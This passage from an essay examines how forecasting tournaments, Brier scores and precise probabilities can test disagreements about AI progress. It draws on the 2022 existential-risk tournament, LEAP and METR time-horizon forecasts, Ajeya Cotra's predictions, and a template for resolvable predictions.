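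The experiment therefore supports the first half of the model, in which beliefs influence interpretation, better than the second half, in which this drives people apart. It also lasted less than half an hour, whereas people have been arguing about AI for years and can choose which events to discuss. The effect could be much stronger in the AI debate, or weaker if opponents keep reminding each other of the other interpretation.

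### A study of disagreement about AI

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute studied whether people who disagree about AI can agree on evidence that would change their minds. They brought together 22 people in two groups. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, put it at 0.12%.

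The two groups worked together to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap between them by about one percentage point.

Biased interpretation can't explain that small number, because the participants were saying in advance how they would respond to an agreed result. They mostly disagreed about what would happen after 2030, which no event before then could settle. But they might not respond as they said they would. When Tetlock's political experts turned out to be wrong, they changed their minds less than they had promised beforehand.

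## Forecasting tournaments: what dates, probabilities and scores change

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same dated questions. The organisers record every answer and score it once the outcome is known, so nobody has to rely on a forecaster's memory. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock (2014) argued that scientists and policymakers could use these contests to make intractable debates tractable. Several tournaments and surveys since 2022 have included questions about AI, and enough of them have now resolved to test his claim.

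### How the Brier score works

The most common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that is certain but wrong scores 1, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. Brier's original version adds the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every score, so scores from different tournaments may not be comparable.

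Suppose one forecaster gives an AI system a 10% chance of passing a certain test by the end of the year, and another gives it 60%.

| Forecast | Score if the system passes | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The system passes, so the second forecaster gets a much better score. The first may still be the better forecaster, because one event can't show how often such events happen. If each forecaster repeated their forecast for many similar events, their average scores would be equal with 35% of the events happening, and the first forecaster's would be better with fewer.

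The likelihood ratio gives the same result. The system's success favours the second forecaster's view by a factor of 6 (0.60/0.10), or about 2.6 bits. A failure would have favoured the first forecaster's view by a factor of 2.25 (0.90/0.40), or about 1.2 bits. Some tournaments use a logarithmic score, which adds these bits across all questions.

Both scoring rules are "proper", which means that forecasters can expect their best score if they report what they really believe. Under the Brier rule, someone who believes the probability is b but reports p can expect a score of

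b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

The forecaster can't change b(1 − b), which depends only on how uncertain they are. The other term is zero only if p equals b, so overstating or understating their confidence makes the expected score worse.

Under some reasonable-looking rules, forecasters can expect a better score if they overstate their confidence. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, without the squaring, someone who believed an event was 60% likely would expect a penalty of 0.48 for forecasting 60% and only 0.40 for forecasting 100%.

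### What "likely" means

Nobody could score Altman's "may" or Marcus's "perhaps" by any of these rules, and firmer words aren't much easier to score. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

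Ten years later, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the planned landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba a "fair" chance of success. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites a history of the invasion which reports that General David Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures. He thought people's misreading of "fair" had been one of the project's main misunderstandings.

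Official definitions of "likely" differ. It means 55 to 80% in American intelligence reports but at least 66% in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so a 60% forecast is "likely" only by the first definition. Publishing a definition doesn't ensure that readers follow it. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues found that people's interpretations of the climate panel's terms differed significantly from its guidelines, even when they had access to the guidelines.

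If someone writes that AI will "likely" pass a test by December and it doesn't, their Brier score is 0.30 if they meant 55% and 0.64 if they meant 80%. They can say afterwards that they meant 55% without lying, because they may never have had an exact probability in mind.

Friedman and colleagues examined how much accuracy people lose by using words instead of numbers, even if everyone agrees on what the words mean. They took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament, rounded them to match common verbal categories, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even with the categories recommended to intelligence analysts. The loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short deadlines or a particular scoring rule.

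If a forecaster's belief b is well founded, rounding it to m adds (m − b)² to the expected score. Forecasts of 56% and 79% are both "likely" in American intelligence reports, and rounding either to the middle of that range adds about 0.013. For forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 100%, rounding adds an average of about 0.002 with seven equal categories, 0.009 with three and 0.021 with two. These increases would make a skilled forecaster's average score of 0.10 about 2%, 9% or 21% worse.

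In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the best forecasters became less accurate when researchers rounded their probabilities to the nearest five percentage points, while ordinary forecasters lost little accuracy even from rounding to the nearest 20. So for most people, a handful of words would work almost as well as numbers if everyone agreed on what the words meant. Disagreement about those meanings is a bigger problem than the lost precision.

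### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that they are about 1.5% of a self-selected group, so they aren't typical of people in general.

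Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again and made new forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They had incentives both to be accurate and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

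Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that after four months of discussion neither group had substantially changed the other's views.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that experts and superforecasters had assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred. The last column shows the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

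| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

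Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% forecast gets 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Participants had stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The experts did better on these AI questions but worse on two about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may have expected technology to advance faster in general, which would have helped their scores on AI and hurt them on climate. Across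 all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

In both groups, the typical forecaster was no more accurate than a simple method that predicted no change or one that extended the existing trend. These methods were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

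The organisers had also hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to trust, but the most and least accurate participants held similar views about the risks up to 2100. The correlation between accuracy and these views was close to zero for every risk. The resolved questions covered several fields, so this is only weak evidence about whether skill at forecasting AI in particular is related to any view of AI risk. Still, neither people who worry about AI risk nor those who don't can cite this tournament as proof that their side forecasts better.

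### Forecasts of the 80% time horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In April and May 2026, the institute asked them to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The record when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours.

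On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months to go.

The experts' median forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's original estimate of the long-run trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4/1.5), or about 1.18 doublings, and there were 255 days left in the year, which works out to one doubling every 216 days. A doubling every four months, as later estimates suggested, would have produced about 6.4 hours by the end of December.

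The experts' other answers implied even slower progress. They gave a 50% chance that a model would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. If the length started at 1.5 hours and doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. Many experts must therefore have either expected the trend to slow or not compared their answers with it.

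An outcome above the median doesn't by itself make a forecast wrong, since a good forecaster's medians should be too low about half the time. Experts have underestimated AI on several questions, however, which is stronger evidence of error. Forecasts for a hard programming test in an earlier survey were also too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* concludes from recent test results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

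Later measurements have been harder to interpret. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR was finding these capabilities harder to measure. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* had anticipated a similar problem. The question is clearly worded and refers to METR's estimate at 80% reliability during 2026, but one trader still expected it to end without an answer. He thought the task suite would soon be unable to measure horizons at 50% reliability, and wondered whether METR would bother to publish the 80% figure. The Mythos result appears to have settled the question by exceeding the three-hour threshold by six minutes.

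### What a numerical miss reveals

Because the LEAP experts gave numerical forecasts of AI's progress at software in 2026, readers could see that their estimates implied a doubling every seven months. A forecast that AI would get "considerably better" would have been right, but it would not have let anyone find which assumption was wrong.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast the best 50% time horizon any AI would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record was then about five hours. She had extended the trend from 2019 to 2025, which gave slightly under 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. In March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called the forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus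 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

That estimate was very uncertain, as she acknowledged. But the model had also solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. She now guessed that agents would reach over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. METR doesn't trust values above 16 hours, so it may never be possible to score either her original median or her new one. Her admission is still informative because readers can see the old number, the reason for it and the evidence that changed her mind.

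Epoch AI analysed a bigger survey, in which 421 people, many of them young AI professionals, made forecasts for the end of 2025. It found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on two technical tests, too low on two others and too high on one. The median was much too low on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion a year against a forecast of $16 billion.

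Some of that error came from the question, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By that December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times its starting level, which would be about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The old figure therefore accounts for roughly half of the error in proportional terms, though Epoch attributes more of the error to underestimated growth. A sceptic and a believer can both do this calculation, and would only have to argue about what forecasters would have predicted had they seen the right figure.

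In the survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. If each camp had made only vague forecasts, both could have claimed that 2025 proved them right. The scores show that the events of 2025 gave little reason to favor either camp.

### Numbers don't replace resolution criteria

Cotra had also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, five at about 80% probability and five at about 20%. She reviewed them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Some were easy to judge. She had given AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got full marks. She had given it a 20% chance of organising a wedding for 100 guests, which clearly hadn't happened.

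She had also given a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. By August AI systems had resolved more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified the results. But several people told her that the systems couldn't explain their work well enough to write the papers. She called the forecast ambiguous and felt it had been "beaten in spirit". Although her probability was clear, her Brier score depends on what "write a paper" includes. It is 0.64 if the forecast counts as true and 0.04 if it counts as false.

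Cotra used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help with the scoring, and their answers differed on whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. Fable's answer was that an AI had probably done so without anyone documenting it, while Sol's was that this probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but marked the result as unclear.

In some surveys, a panel decides what happened. LEAP's AGI question defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. Respondents predict whether most LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists, so, as with Metaculus's resolution councils, they have to predict the panel's judgment as well as AI progress.

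Another LEAP question caused confusion for this reason. It asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of events. A respondent who was sure the panel would split 60 to 40 between "slow" and "moderate" would answer 60% for "slow", but this doesn't mean they see a 60% chance of slow progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers noticed this kind of error in the published results and the institute corrected it.

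The three choices may also have affected the answers. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI by 2030. Anyone who expected much less progress had no option that matched their view.

### How much a few results can prove

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios from the 2022 tournament gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' expectations about AI, which would move someone from even odds to more than 98% confidence in them. This assumes the four results are independent, which they probably aren't, since the same improvement in language models could have caused them all. If they amount to a single piece of evidence of average strength, the ratio is only about 2.8 to 1, and the same person would be 74% confident. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, but it can't be determined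 from the scores.

More questions would help, but the next set from that tournament won't be resolved until 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91). Eight years of waiting will therefore probably provide almost no evidence.

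With so few results, luck also has a large effect on the rankings. In a contest with hundreds of entrants, someone who makes extreme forecasts and gets lucky can easily finish ahead of the most skilled forecaster. A good score over many years and many subjects is much stronger evidence of skill than a single win.

Some questions also get into tournaments mainly because they are easy to judge. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* points out that clear-cut questions don't represent the messiness of real situations. For AI the problem is worse, because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI to learn. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching the milestones in her forecasts 30 to 50% faster than she had expected, but for this reason she didn't think she should automatically raise her probabilities for much bigger changes by a similar amount.

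Even when both sides accept a result, they can explain it differently. A believer can say the experts underestimated the time horizon because AI is improving faster than they realised. Naam would say it is improving quickly only on tidy test problems. He reports that the 80% horizon in OpenAI's own research grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict. To find out who is right, both sides would also need to forecast performance on real work, such as OpenAI's internal horizon at the end of 2027. They would need to agree beforehand on how to allow for researchers giving better models harder problems.

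### In defence of arguments without numbers

Some people who run tournaments accept much of this criticism. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to studying existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They argue for better questions and explanations as well as better forecasts.

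Finding the right question can improve a debate even if nobody puts a number on the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor did this by separating the invention of AI methods from their adoption, which was more useful than a more precise probability would have been. Before that, a forecaster might have given a precise probability that AI would "transform medicine" without noticing that passing a medical exam and changing how hospitals work could happen decades apart.

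The same is true of some arguments that turned out to be wrong. Dreyfus was wrong about chess computers, but he asked how a player notices which moves are worth considering, which was a deeper question than whether a computer would be champion by 1967.

Numbers can also help people find good questions. A question is a good test of two views if the people who hold them give very different probabilities and the two sides don't both consider the same outcome nearly certain. The question about Bostrom fails the second condition. The participants in the institute's study of disagreement about AI risk had to put numbers on their beliefs to discover how little their best questions would settle.

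### A template for public AI forecasts

A forecaster can use a short table to set out the six parts of a resolvable prediction, a rule for what happens if nobody can carry out the test, and how each result would change the forecaster's view of the broader question. The example here turns "AI systems will be truly general before long" into a forecast, using invented numbers.

| Part | What the forecaster writes |
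|---|---|
| Term | "General" means that one publicly available AI system, with the same harness throughout, can do many kinds of desk work |
| Denominator | 200 unpublished assignments, five from each of 40 desk occupations drawn at random from an official list |
| Threshold | In at least 36 of the occupations, its work is at least as good as an experienced professional's on three of the five assignments |
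| Date | 31 December 2028 |
| Judge | A named testing organisation with no stake in an AI company, using professionals who don't know who did the work |
| If the test can't go ahead | The forecast is void, and the forecaster says so publicly |
| Probability | 30% |
| Broader claim | AI will be able to do most desk jobs by 2032: 23% now, 65% if the forecast comes true, 5% if it doesn't |

The threshold requires a pass in 36 separate occupations because "general" implies breadth, and a high average could hide complete failure in half of them. Someone who thinks general intelligence must include physical skills or learning on the job could reasonably object to this definition, and can propose a different test before anyone knows the result.

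The probabilities in the last two rows must also fit together. The forecaster expects to end up at 65% with a probability of 0.30 and at 5% with a probability of 0.70, and the average of these has to equal their present belief:

0.30 × 65% + 0.70 × 5% = 23%

If it didn't, the forecaster would already expect to change their mind in a particular direction, and should do so now. This row also shows whether the test matters. A forecaster who would move only from 23% to 25% after a success thinks the test is almost irrelevant to whether AI will be able to do most desk jobs, however precise their forecast of the result.
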